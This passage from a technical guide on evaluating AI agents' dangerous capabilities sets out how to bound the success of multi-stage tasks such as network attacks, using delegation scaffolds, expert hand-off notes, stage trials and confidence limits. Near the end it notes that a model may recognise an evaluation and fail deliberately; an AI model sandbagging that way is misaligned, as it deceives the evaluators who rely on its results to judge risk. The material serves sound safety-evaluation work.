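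Costs are hard to predict because a few runs can make far more calls than the rest. At depth 2, GPT-5's recursive runs on OOLONG cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Spending more doesn't reliably raise scores, either. Gao and colleagues found that scores generally rose with cost on maths and file-download tasks but not on most of the others.

### Who divided the task

A successful delegation experiment can show that a model is good at planning or only that it can follow someone else's plan. The experiments differ greatly in how much of the plan people supplied.

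| Experiment | What people supplied | What the model decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | Tools for creating subagents, and training in their use | The subtasks and the number and roles of subagents |
| Sun and colleagues | Branching tools and instructions to plan before acting | When to branch and for what |
| Zhang and colleagues | A Python session and worked examples | How to cut up the text and what to ask |
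| Meyerson and colleagues | The size of each step and the full strategy | The next move |

The million-step result is little evidence of whether GPT-4.1 mini could organise a long task, because it never had to. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated carrying out a strategy from finding one. They note that models most often suggested this same strategy when they weren't given one, so GPT-4.1 mini might have found it, but people still divided the task into single moves. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had agents divide the problem themselves, with promising results.

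In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, recursion helped GPT-5.2 more when the prompt included hints on how to divide the problems. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made up of linked smaller ones, the model solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with recursion, and 65.6% with recursion and hints. Without hints, recursion raised the score on chess problems from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered it on maths from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints, the maths score rose to 32.0%. An evaluator who tested recursion only on maths and without hints would have concluded that it made the model perform worse.

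The right result to use in the bound depends on the threat. A bound on misuse should use the model's score when it is given a good division of the work, because a human attacker can supply a plan and published accounts of real attacks already divide the work into stages. For a model acting without human help, the evaluator can leave out a plan written for the particular task but should still include general advice on dividing work, because anyone can put that advice in a scaffold in advance.

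*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's as an open measurement problem. We don't have to separate them to set an upper bound on misuse, because an attacker benefits from both.

### What to run

An evaluator should compare at least three scaffolds: a single agent with tuned compaction, a coordinator that divides the task itself, and a coordinator that receives a division written by an expert. The tested model should fill every role at first, because a stronger subagent would add capabilities the tested model lacks. A later test can put the strongest available model in the coordinator's role. All the agents need access to the same environment, so that a login or file obtained by one remains available to the next.

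Each scaffold should run at the same total token budget and again at a larger one, perhaps five times as high. The total has to include tokens used by the coordinator, every subagent and any failed calls. The single agent should get the larger budget too, or the evaluator could mistake the benefit of extra tokens for the benefit of delegation.

With the same total number of tokens, an agent that delegates to subagents could take several times as many steps as one that works in a single context. In the earlier example, 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each used about 10 million tokens in a single context. If ten subagents take ten of those steps each, they use about 1 million, plus another million if each carries 10,000 tokens of instructions and notes. This is a real advantage of delegation, but the evaluator should report the number of steps so that readers can see where a gain came from.

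At AISI's average of $10 per long cyber run, 40 runs with each of the three scaffolds would cost about $1,200. Repeating them at five times the budget might cost up to $6,000 more. Before the final test, the evaluator should tune the coordinator's prompt on practice tasks and include worked examples of delegation. Zhang and colleagues found that such examples improved results on OOLONG even when they came from unrelated tasks.

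If delegation doesn't raise the score, the evaluator should check the transcripts before concluding that delegation can't help. The coordinator may have done all the work itself, or the subagents may have lacked tools or essential facts. The evaluator should also compare the result with the success rate predicted from stage trials. If delegated runs do much worse than predicted, the cause may be poor division of the task or poor notes, and a later scaffold could improve both.

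## Using an ideal hand-off between stages as a ceiling

An evaluator can't test scaffolds that nobody has built yet. The main workaround is to start each stage with better context than any scaffold is likely to supply, measure the model's success rate at each stage, and multiply the rates. If the product is still low, better context management alone is unlikely to let the model complete the task. But the product is an upper bound only under assumptions that stage trials can't fully check, and a badly written hand-off note can make it too low or uselessly high.

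### Five conditions

As in the matched comparison, the evaluator saves copies of full runs at the start of a stage and continues from each copy under five conditions. The success rates below are hypothetical and extend the example from that comparison.

| Condition | What the agent gets | One stage | Eight stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default scaffold | The history as the standard scaffold leaves it | 65% | 3% |
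| Tuned scaffold | The same history, managed with the best settings from tuning | 70% | 6% |
| Model note | A fresh context and the best of several notes that models wrote | 76% | 11% |
| Expert note | A fresh context and a note that a human expert wrote from the complete record | 80% | 17% |
| Corrected state | An expert note, plus an environment with earlier mistakes repaired | 86% | 30% |

Going from the default to the tuned scaffold shows how much the agent was losing to poor settings. The model note then shows how much it gains from dropping its old history. The expert note adds human judgement about what matters, so the further gain is a rough guide to how much better future summaries could be. Correcting the state removes damage that no change to the context can undo. This step belongs in the ladder because a better scaffold might have prevented some of the mistakes that caused the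 damage.

This ladder combines ideas from several published experiments and is not an established protocol, so an evaluator who uses it has to defend each part. It also takes a lot of expert time, because every saved copy has its own history and needs its own note. Eight stages with ten copies each would need 80 notes. An evaluator could add the no-history condition from *CompAct-Bench* at the bottom of the ladder with fairly little extra work.

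The closest published design is in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), which uses 56 small text games with hidden rules, built for the study. An agent plays eight rounds of a game, each from a different starting position, and scores from 0 to 5 for how far it gets. The table shows GPT-6.1-Sol's average score in the last four rounds, on the ten games where short notes lowered its score the most.

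| What carries over between rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note, based on the previous note and the latest round | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note, based on the record of every round | 3.47 |
| The complete record, which a new agent reads | 4.29 |
| The complete history, with the same agent throughout | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did not reduce performance when the new one had the complete record. This gives some support for using fresh-context trials to represent an agent partway through a run. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one, and asking the writer to list its evidence or keep a ledger of confirmed facts made little difference. Whoever writes a note for the ladder should therefore work from the complete record. Liu picked the ten games with the largest losses, so the losses reported here are larger than usual. The agent with its full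 history scored 2.59 points higher than the chain of notes on these ten games, compared with 0.64 points higher across all 56.

The best format for a note also depends on the model. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, had models continue 739 synthetic tasks that another model had started. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 42.8% of tasks with a prose summary and on 52.1% with a structured list of facts, commitments and completed actions. But Kimi K2 scored 9 points lower on tool-use tasks with the structured list than with a transcript of the latest steps, and 6 points higher on conversation tasks. The ladder therefore uses the best of several model notes.

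### When the product is a ceiling

Let $q_i$ now stand for the success rate at stage $i$ under the most favourable condition. The product of these rates is a ceiling on full-run success if the agent has to pass every stage in order, it gets no more attempts at a stage than the trials allowed, and the transport assumption holds.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, define the transport assumption for trials that start from prepared states. In words, the next success is never likelier than it was in the stage trial, whatever has happened before. In symbols,

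$$\Pr(\text{pass stage } i \mid h) \le q_i \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that reaches stage } i.$$

The history $h$ includes the contents of the agent's memory, the state of the scaffold and any random choices along the way. The chance $r_i$ of passing stage $i$ in a full run is an average of these probabilities over all the histories that reach the stage. If none of them exceeds $q_i$, their average can't either, so

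$$P_{\text{full run}} = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n \le q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n .$$

The scaffold doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound covers any future scaffold that can't push success at a stage above $q_i$. That is a lot to assume, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues are clear that the stage trials don't test it. Full runs can refute the assumption if they pass some stage clearly more often than the trials did. They can't confirm it, because they contain only the histories that today's scaffolds produce. (The measured rates are also estimates, so the evaluator needs formulas that allow for chance and for retries.)

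There is modest evidence that success rates measured from prepared states can carry over to other runs. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) compared two versions of a model, one with further reinforcement learning, on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They measured how often each version got within two actions of success, and how often it finished from a different set of such positions. Together, the two measurements predicted most of the pattern that appeared when one version took over the other's runs. However, the last two actions of a chore are much easier than the late stages of a network attack.

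The trained version also reached those positions about six times as often. The states an agent reaches depend on how well it worked earlier, so states saved from today's runs may be worse than those a better scaffold would leave. The corrected-state condition allows for some of that difference.

### A cause that several stages share

The cap has to hold for each target, not just on average across targets. Suppose the model passes every stage against the 10% of companies that run software it is good at attacking, and fails every stage against the rest. Stage trials on randomly chosen companies would give a success rate of 10% at each stage. For a two-stage attack, the product is 1%, but the true success rate is 10%, because any run that passes the first stage also passes the second.

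Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the general version, in which a single hidden cause decides every attempt and is favourable with probability $r$. Multiplying the success rates of two stages gives $r^2$, but the true rate of passing both is $r$. The gap widens with more stages. At 10% per stage, the product for eight stages is one in 100 million, but the agent still succeeds one time in ten. The transport assumption fails here because passing the first stage shows that the target is easy, which makes the next success much more likely than it was in the trials.

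As with the earlier mix of easy and hard task versions, an evaluator who knows what makes a target easy can solve this by getting separate results for each type of target. If an attacker can choose whom to attack, the bound should then use the results for the easiest type.

Some shared causes are harder to see. For example, a model might refuse to help in some runs and cooperate fully in others. The evaluator can check for such causes by taking a single target through all the stages, starting each stage with a fresh context and an expert note, and continuing only the successful attempts. If the share of attempts that pass every stage is well above the product of the separate rates, the stages share a cause of success or failure and the product is not a ceiling. The evaluator can use the rate for the whole chain instead.

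### Learning from earlier attempts

The assumption can also fail when an agent learns from experience. An agent that fails at stage six, records why and tries again may do better than any agent that starts the stage fresh. Two methods from 2025 improved agents this way without changing their weights, so a bound has to allow for such gains.

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents saved short lessons from tasks they judged themselves to have passed or failed, then looked up the relevant ones before each new task. This raised the success rates of three models by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built a playbook of strategies from the results of an agent's actions, without giving the agent the correct answers. This method beat other ways of adapting the context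 by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks. Gains like these compound over a long task. If experience raised the success rate at each of eight stages from 80% to 88.3%, success on the whole task would rise from 17% to 37%.

Other experiments found little or no benefit beyond that of trying again. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), an agent got up to six attempts at a computer task, and none of three methods for learning from failure consistently did better than retrying without memory. One method helped GPT-5.4 nano finish online shopping tasks in fewer attempts but slightly delayed GLM-4.7-FlashX. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) restarted failed visual puzzles with and without a record of the failure, and the record had no clear effect on completion. A study of agents fixing real Python bugs, *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), had too little data to tell whether memory raised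 the pass rate.

An agent may need some successes to learn from, which would help explain the results. In *Hippo* (2026), memories of earlier attempts raised the WebArena success rate by 23.0 points on tasks where most of those attempts had succeeded, 13.0 points where most had failed, and only 3.3 points where all had failed. *SEAR* (2026), a study of robot-control agents, also found that saved experience adds little when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

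An agent that fails almost every full run of a dangerous task can still pass each stage fairly often, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from.

Stage trials should therefore let the agent gain experience. The evaluator can let it practise on other versions of the task, save its lessons and supply them along with the hand-off note. The agent should also attempt the same stage several times with its memory intact, so that the evaluator can use the highest success rate as $q_i$. If the rate is still rising at the last attempt, the evaluator hasn't yet found a cap.

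Keeping every version of the saved lessons is worthwhile. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model rewrote 18,282 tokens of accumulated lessons into 122 tokens. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no lessons. An evaluator who kept only the last version would have concluded that experience made the agent worse.

### Routes that skip a stage

Using the product also means assuming that the model can't bypass a stage. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested how well stage rates predict full-run success on ten tasks made up of steps such as running code and solving maths problems. Most of the tests used GPT-4o. Each task had 100 full runs and 100 trials of every stage, and the paper checked whether the true success rate fell within the 97.5% confidence interval calculated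 from the stages.

The interval missed the true success rate on one of the ten tasks when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every stage in order. When only the final answer mattered, it missed on seven, and the estimates were too low because agents reached the right answer in ways that the list of stages didn't allow for. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depended on each other, so they expect the problem to be worse in realistic work, where there are more ways to proceed.

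The good match under strict grading suggests that multiplying stage rates is reasonable when the agent follows the stages, at least on short tasks with little history to carry. In the one task where the estimate was too low, few runs had passed the first stage, and their poor work held back the trials of the second. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, against a true rate of 1%. Repairing the state can therefore move an estimate from too low to safely above the true rate.

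Network attacks offer many shortcuts, like the unintended route that GPT-5.2-Codex took through one cyber range. An agent might find a backup of the target data on the second server and never need the remaining six stages. If $s$ is the chance of succeeding by any route that skips a stage, the bound becomes

$$P_{\text{full run}} \le q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n + s .$$

To estimate $s$, the evaluator can grade full runs on the outcome alone and count the successes that skipped a stage. Experts should also search for shortcuts that the agent hasn't found yet. Defining each stage more broadly makes $s$ smaller. For example, defining a stage as "gain control of the database server" instead of "use the stolen password to log in" covers every exploit that achieves control, not just one.

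### Notes that leave out something useful

An expert note gives a ceiling only if no scaffold could supply anything more useful, but a complete history is sometimes more useful. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 software tasks. Three other agents then took over from the same files, with four amounts of information about the earlier work.

| What the new agent got | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
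|---|---|---|---|
| The files only | 46.4% | 42.5% | 34.3% |
| The files and a prose summary | 51.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| The files and structured notes | 50.8% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| The files and the complete log | 52.5% | 49.2% | 49.2% |

All three did best with the complete log, by 1 to 5 points over the better kind of note. Each lead is small enough to be chance, but all are in the same direction. The logs were fairly short, with a typical starting prompt of 87,000 characters, so context rot could have cancelled little of the benefit of the complete log. A model wrote the notes, and a human expert might have written better ones.

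The text games gave the same result more clearly. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 4.29 with the complete record and 3.47 with a note based on it. Raising the note's limit from 300 to 1,500 characters didn't help. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 also did better with the full history (57.9%) than with any of the summaries.

An evaluator should therefore add a condition with the complete history wherever it fits in the context window, and use whichever condition gives the highest success rate at each stage. A fresh context plus a searchable copy of the history is also worth trying, because it keeps the context short, as a note does, and lets the model look up anything the note left out.

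The history should come from the tested model. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports that agents do worse when they continue from another model's raw history. For one pair of Claude models, telling the agent that a different model had done the earlier work did not remove the penalty. A stage trial that used another model's history could therefore give too low a success rate.

### Notes that give away the solution

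The opposite mistake is to write a note that does the agent's work for it. Liu also tested notes by the games' designer, which stated the hidden rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weakest of the six models, won 0.6% of rounds with no note and 95.8% with the designer's. Even with its full history, it won only 14% of later rounds in the 31 games where Liu tested this. The designer's note supplied knowledge that the model had mostly failed to work out from its own experience, and better context management would not have provided it.

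Li and colleagues included a similar condition, in which GPT-5.4 got a description of the correct target state. It met every requirement on 85.3% of tasks, compared with 57.9% when it got the full history. Many of these tasks required the model to report the current state, so part of the 27-point gain must have come from copying the answer.

A success rate obtained with a leaky note can still be a valid ceiling, but it is too high to be useful. If the model succeeds at each stage 95% of the time, the ceiling for eight stages is 66%. That could hardly support an argument that the model is unable to do the task, even if it could do almost nothing without the expert.

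It is safer to limit what the expert may write and use the resulting success rate as it is than to correct for the help afterwards by discounting the rate. Højmark and colleagues tested a discounting method in which an expert picks the agent's next action from a ranked list of the agent's own suggestions. If the expert picks the suggestion at position $i$, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by $1/(i(i+1))$. This halves the estimate even when the expert takes the first suggestion and any of the others would have worked, so ten such steps would bring it below 0.1%. In their tests, the estimates were far too low and had little relation to the true success rates.

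### Rules for hand-off notes

A note should contain what an excellent scaffold could have extracted from the run, and nothing that depends on knowing the solution.

| The note may contain | The note must leave out |
|---|---|
| Any fact in the record, with names and addresses copied exactly | Facts about the target that the run never uncovered |
| Failed attempts and their error messages | The reason for a failure, if nothing in the record reveals it |
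| Conclusions that a current model can draw from the record | Conclusions that depend on knowing the solution |
| The goal of the next stage | The command, exploit or answer that achieves it |
| A general plan, if an attacker could supply one | A plan based on inside knowledge of this target |

Conclusions are the hardest case. An expert reading the record may infer from two odd error messages which server holds the data, even though the agent didn't. The evaluator can give the same record to the strongest available model several times and allow the conclusion in the hand-off if the model reaches it at least once. One success is enough because the bound already has to allow for that model writing the summaries.

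The choice of what to include can also reveal part of the solution. An expert who knows that stage six needs a certain password will put it at the top of the note, even if the record contains fifty others. Two experts should therefore write separate notes, one having seen the solution and the other not. The difference in success rates between the two notes shows how much the informed choice of facts helped.

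Shao and colleagues gave their security agents a hint about which services were which, without revealing the file the agent had to find, the value inside it, any login details or the final answer. They fixed the wording before the main test. Hand-off notes should be similarly restrained, and a second person should check every sentence in them against the record before the trials begin.

The evaluator should also test the notes on practice versions of the task, because agents can fail to use even an accurate note. In Liu's games, several of the designer's notes stated every rule, but agents couldn't use them until someone reworded them. An unusable note would make the ceiling too low.

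A much weaker model can help detect leaks. If it does poorly with model-written notes but nearly matches the tested model when both use the expert's note, that note probably contains part of the solution. The evaluator should then look for the sentence responsible, remove it and repeat the trials. If two experts' notes give different success rates and nobody can find a leak, the evaluator should use the higher rate for the bound. With success rates of 80% and 90% per stage, the ceiling for eight stages would be 43%, not 17%.

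## Calculating the upper bound

Stage trials with ideal hand-offs give a success rate for each stage. To get a single figure for the whole task, the evaluator multiplies these rates, allowing for both bad luck in the trials and attackers who try more than once. Whether a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning can affect the result more than anything else.

### A five-stage example

The table gives hypothetical success rates for a network attack with five stages.

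| Stage | In full runs | Half the penalty recovered | With ideal hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| All five stages | 1.9% | 6.4% | 15.1% |
| At least one success in 20 independent attempts | 32% | 73% | 96% |

If the transport assumption holds, the upper bound on the success rate for one attempt is 15.1%. This is eight times the full-run success rate, although no stage improved by more than 30 percentage points. At the full-run rate, an evaluator who made 20 full runs would see no successes 68% of the time.

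The last row uses the standard formula for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $P$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-P)^k .$$

The middle column shows how much the result depends on future scaffolds. If better context management recovers a share $\lambda$ of each stage's penalty, the success rate for the whole task is the product of $r_i + \lambda(q_i - r_i)$ over the stages, where $r_i$ and $q_i$ are the full-run and ideal hand-off rates. Recovering a quarter of each penalty gives 3.7%, half gives 6.4% and three-quarters gives 10.1%.

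The halfway figure is a sensitivity check, not a forecast, because stage trials don't show how much of the penalty later scaffolds will recover. Nobody knows whether the partial recovery in LOCA-bench would hold for network attacks or next year's methods, so an upper bound has to use the right-hand column.

The full-run rates are also hard to measure at late stages because, as Peng and colleagues point out, only runs that have passed every earlier stage provide data on a later one. Of 100 full runs in this example, about 63 would reach stage three, 32 stage four and 9 stage five. Two successes in nine runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 60%. The ceiling avoids this problem because it doesn't use the full-run rates.

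### Zero successes and the upper limit for one stage

Suppose the model fails all ten trials of stage five. Its measured success rate for that stage is zero, and so is the product for the whole task. But a model with a 20% chance of passing the stage would fail ten trials in a row 11% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the true rate is zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) warns that the usual estimate of the standard error doesn't help, because it is also zero when there are no successes.

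The evaluator should use an upper confidence limit instead. This is the highest true rate that the trials haven't ruled out at the chosen confidence. With a true rate of $p$, the chance of $m$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^m$. Setting this equal to the accepted error $\alpha$ gives the limit

$$p_{\max} = 1-\alpha^{1/m}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so ten failures give a limit of 26% and forty failures give 7%. For larger numbers of trials, the limit is close to $3/m$.

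Ruling out a 1% success rate with full runs therefore takes about 300 failures in a row, or 299 by the exact calculation in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. At AISI's average of $10 per long cyber run, those runs would cost about $3,000 per task.

Stage trials can produce stronger evidence from fewer failures. Kaur shows that a failure is informative only if a dangerous model would have been much more likely to succeed than a safe one. If a dangerous model passes a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failure makes the dangerous hypothesis nine times less likely relative to the safe one. If the dangerous model passes once in 1,000 trials and the safe one once in 2,000, it takes about 4,400 failures to provide the same evidence. A capable model will often pass a single stage when it starts from a good hand-off, so failures there are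 much more informative than failures in full runs that almost never succeed.

### Limits for several stages at once

When the model has some successes, the same idea applies. If it passes $x$ of $m$ trials, the upper limit is the rate $p$ at which a result of $x$ or fewer would occur with probability $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j}=\alpha .$$

This is called the Clopper–Pearson limit in statistical software. With five stages, the evaluator needs all five limits to hold at once. If each limit has at most a 1% chance of being too low, the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%.

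Suppose each stage gets 40 trials, and the trials reproduce the example's ideal hand-off rates exactly. The stage limits are then 98%, 92%, 85%, 77% and 69%, and their product is 41%. Allowing for chance therefore raises the ceiling from 15% to 41%.

Multiplying the limits is safe but very cautious, because it allows for the worst luck at every stage simultaneously. Peng and colleagues give an approximation in which errors at different stages partly cancel. Adapted to the ceiling alone, with $m_i$ trials at stage $i$ and $\hat P$ the product of the measured rates, it is

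$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln \hat P)\approx\sum_i\frac{1-q_i}{m_i q_i}.$$

The 95% upper limit is then about $\hat P e^{1.645\,s}$, where $s$ is the square root of this variance. The table compares the two methods for a measured product of 15.1%.

| Trials per stage | Total trials | Product of five limits | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 72% | 34% |
| 40 | 200 | 41% | 23% |
| 100 | 500 | 30% | 20% |
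| 400 | 2,000 | 22% | 17% |

Ten trials per stage are too few. With a hundred, the approximation comes within five points of the measured product, and further trials improve it slowly. Even if each stage trial cost $10, the price of a whole long run, 500 of them would cost $5,000, so the experts who write the hand-off notes may well cost more than the computing.

The approximation is suitable for planning how many trials to run, but it is unreliable when there are few trials or a success rate is near zero. For the final figure, Peng and colleagues recommend resampling complete tasks, which keeps results from the same task together. Their reason is that stage estimates sharing tasks, saved copies or agent states tend to err in the same direction, so the simple formula understates the uncertainty.

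Repeating trials from a few saved copies causes a similar problem. Some copies are easier than others, and more trials from the same copy can't show how the model does on the rest. If an evaluator has $c$ copies and runs $t$ trials from each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

$$\frac{\tau^2}{c}+\frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{c\,t},$$

where $\rho$ is the success rate from a given copy, $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ between copies and $E$ is an average over copies. Only the second term shrinks with more trials per copy. In their example of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5 points.

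If the success rates of saved copies were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, four trials from each of ten copies would give only about as much precision as 20 independent trials. One trial from each of 40 copies would give the precision of 40 independent trials, but would need 40 hand-off notes. The evaluator has to weigh the extra precision against the experts' time, and must not report 40 trials from ten copies as 40 independent trials.

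### The milestone method and a record of forty failures

Researchers have estimated the risk that a model completes a dangerous task by multiplying its success rates on the task's stages since at least 2024, when Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In their milestone method, a trial of one stage can start from a human-written solution to the earlier stages or from a run in which a model reached that stage.

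The method lets evaluators estimate low success rates. If four stages each have a 10% success rate, an evaluator would need 10,000 full runs on average to see one success, but 100 trials of each stage would probably produce about ten successes per stage. Højmark and colleagues proved that when the number of full runs equals the number of trials per stage, the product of the stage success rates varies no more between evaluations than the full-run success rate does. Their proof assumes that the agent must pass the stages in order.

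Phuong and colleagues used the method on tasks related to self-proliferation, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. They tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unguided trials at every stage. Assuming beforehand that every success rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely, Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% probability that the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700.

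Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues recalculated what this record supports without prior assumptions about the success rates, treating the forty failures as a single result. If every stage had the same success rate $p$, forty failures would occur with probability $(1-p)^{40}$, which falls to 2.5% when $p$ is 8.8%. With four stages at 8.8%, a complete attempt would succeed 0.006% of the time, or about once in 16,600 attempts. This is the worst case, because unequal rates that fit the record equally well would give a lower product.

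Calculating a separate limit for each stage would have given a much weaker bound. Splitting the 2.5% error between the stages gives each a limit of 40%, and the product of the four limits is 2.5%, about 400 times as high as the joint bound. If all four rates were near 40%, forty failures would be almost impossible, but calculating the limits separately ignores this.

The joint calculation is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of trials beforehand and every trial fails. If even one trial succeeds, the evaluator needs another method, such as separate limits. A plan that allows switching between the methods needs its own error calculation. An evaluator who keeps running trials until the results look good can't use either formula as it stands.

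### When a failure erases progress and when it doesn't

A figure for one complete attempt doesn't account for retries, such as when the agent fails at stage three and tries again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count stage attempts, where each try at a stage uses up one attempt. They compare two extremes. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to stage one. Under full retention, the agent keeps every stage it has passed and retries only the one it failed.

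Let the agent have $B$ stage attempts for a task of $n$ stages. Under full reset it needs $n$ successes in a row, and such a streak can end at only $B-n+1$ points. Each possible streak has a probability of at most the product of the stage rates, so

$$P_{\text{reset}}\le(B-n+1)\,q_1q_2\cdots q_n .$$

Under full retention, the $n$ successes can fall anywhere among the $B$ attempts, which allows many more combinations:

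$$P_{\text{retained}}\le\binom{B}{n}\,q_1q_2\cdots q_n .$$

These bounds also cover an agent that decides for itself when to retry, if the transport assumption holds and the agent can't skip a stage.

The difference between the two cases is very large for the forty failures. Suppose the developer wants to claim with 97.5% confidence that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure erases all progress, the formula supports that claim for up to 169 stage attempts, and a more exact computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports the claim for only 10. (Under full reset, the limit is 166 if the developer counts complete attempts, because most of them end at the first stage.)

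Running more trials helps much less when the agent keeps its progress than when it resets. The next table shows how many stage attempts a record of failures at four stages can cover at the same risk and confidence. The reset figures use the simple formula.

| Failures at each of four stages | Failure erases everything | Agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
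| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Going from 10 to 40 trials per stage increases the number of attempts covered more than 200-fold under full reset, but less than fourfold under full retention. To cover a million stage attempts with a risk of at most one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures in total under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

Better context management moves a deployment towards full retention. A simple agent that loses the password it found in stage two has to find it again, so the loss works like a reset. An agent that writes the password to a file can carry on after compaction, a crash or a failed later stage. A coordinator can also preserve progress by keeping the results of finished stages and sending a new subagent to retry the failed stage. A scaffold improvement can therefore raise the risk even if it leaves every stage's success rate unchanged.

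A single checkpoint removes most of the benefit of resets. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a formula for tasks with checkpoints, where a failure sends the agent back only to the last one. With $s$ segments between checkpoints, the number of combinations is $\binom{B-n+s}{s}$. Splitting the four stages into two pairs with one checkpoint cuts the number of attempts that the forty failures cover from 169 to 20.

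The simple formulas are useful only when success is rare. In the five-stage example, the retention formula gives a figure far above 100% for ten stage attempts. The evaluator can calculate the exact figure one attempt at a time instead. Let $W_R(i)$ be the chance of finishing with $R$ attempts left after passing $i$ stages, and let $b(i)$ be the number of passed stages the agent still has after a failure. Then

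$$W_R(i)=q_{i+1}W_{R-1}(i+1)+(1-q_{i+1})W_{R-1}(b(i)),$$

with $W_R(n)=1$ and $W_0(i)=0$ for an unfinished task. Applied to the five-stage example with ten stage attempts, this gives the following results.

| Stage rates | Failure erases everything | Agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full runs | 4.6% | 40% |
| Half the penalty recovered | 15% | 72% |
| Ideal hand-offs | 32% | 92% |

The agent is more likely to finish with full-run rates and saved progress than with ideal hand-offs and full resets. An evaluator who improved the notes but still assumed that each failure ended the attack could miss most of the risk.

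Some targets erase an attacker's progress. A defender who notices an intrusion may change every password and rebuild the affected servers, and a failed exploit may crash the only machine that gives access to the next one. The evaluator can assume a reset in such cases, but should base it on how the target behaves, because a reset caused only by today's scaffold having poor memory may not occur with a later scaffold.

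### Attempts that share a cause

The 96% figure for 20 attempts is correct only if the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the agent has a 30.2% chance per attempt on half of the possible targets, and the other half are impossible. The average chance per attempt is still 15.1%, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts on a random target is only 50%. If the agent always succeeds on 15.1% of targets and always fails on the rest, that chance stays at 15.1% regardless of the number of attempts.

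The true success rate can be higher than the product of the stage success rates if a shared cause affects several stages. Repeated attempts on the same target can also share a cause, but this makes the chance of at least one success lower than the formula for independent attempts gives. That formula is therefore cautious for a randomly chosen target, provided the rate for one complete attempt is a valid ceiling and the agent doesn't learn between attempts. If the attacker can choose targets or spread attempts over many of them, the evaluator shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

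Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that measuring the correlation in a small test and extrapolating generally can't work without further assumptions. They used public data with 10,000 attempts at each of a set of maths and coding problems to work out what an evaluator could have learned from only 16 attempts per problem. Even with unlimited problems of the same kind, 16 attempts at each would have left the chance of failing 1,000 attempts in a row uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and the problems.

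The evaluator can still calculate a safe upper limit. Suppose the test makes $m$ attempts on each of a random set of targets, and let $a$ be the lower confidence limit on the share of targets where every attempt fails. Singh and Singh show that the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, for $k$ at least as large as $m$, is no higher than

$$1-a^{k/m}.$$

For example, if five attempts on each of 60 targets all fail, $a$ is 95.1% at 95% confidence, and the limit for 20 attempts is 18%. The evaluator can apply this calculation to chains of stage trials with ideal notes. These chains already include any causes the stages share. The calculation doesn't apply if the evaluator gives extra attempts to targets that look hard, because the number of attempts then depends on earlier results.

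Test results can also be misleading if a model recognises the evaluation and fails deliberately. Every failure then has the same cause, so hundreds more would add little evidence about what the model can do. Kaur notes that models can underperform strategically in this way, and none of the confidence limits above allow for it.

Adaptive retries raise the success rate because the agent can use its attempts where it needs them. Allowing the five-stage agent up to two tries at each stage, or ten in total, raises its success rate with ideal hand-offs from 15.1% to 54%. Letting it divide the same ten attempts freely raises the rate to 92%, since it rarely needs a second try at the first stage and can use more of them on the last.

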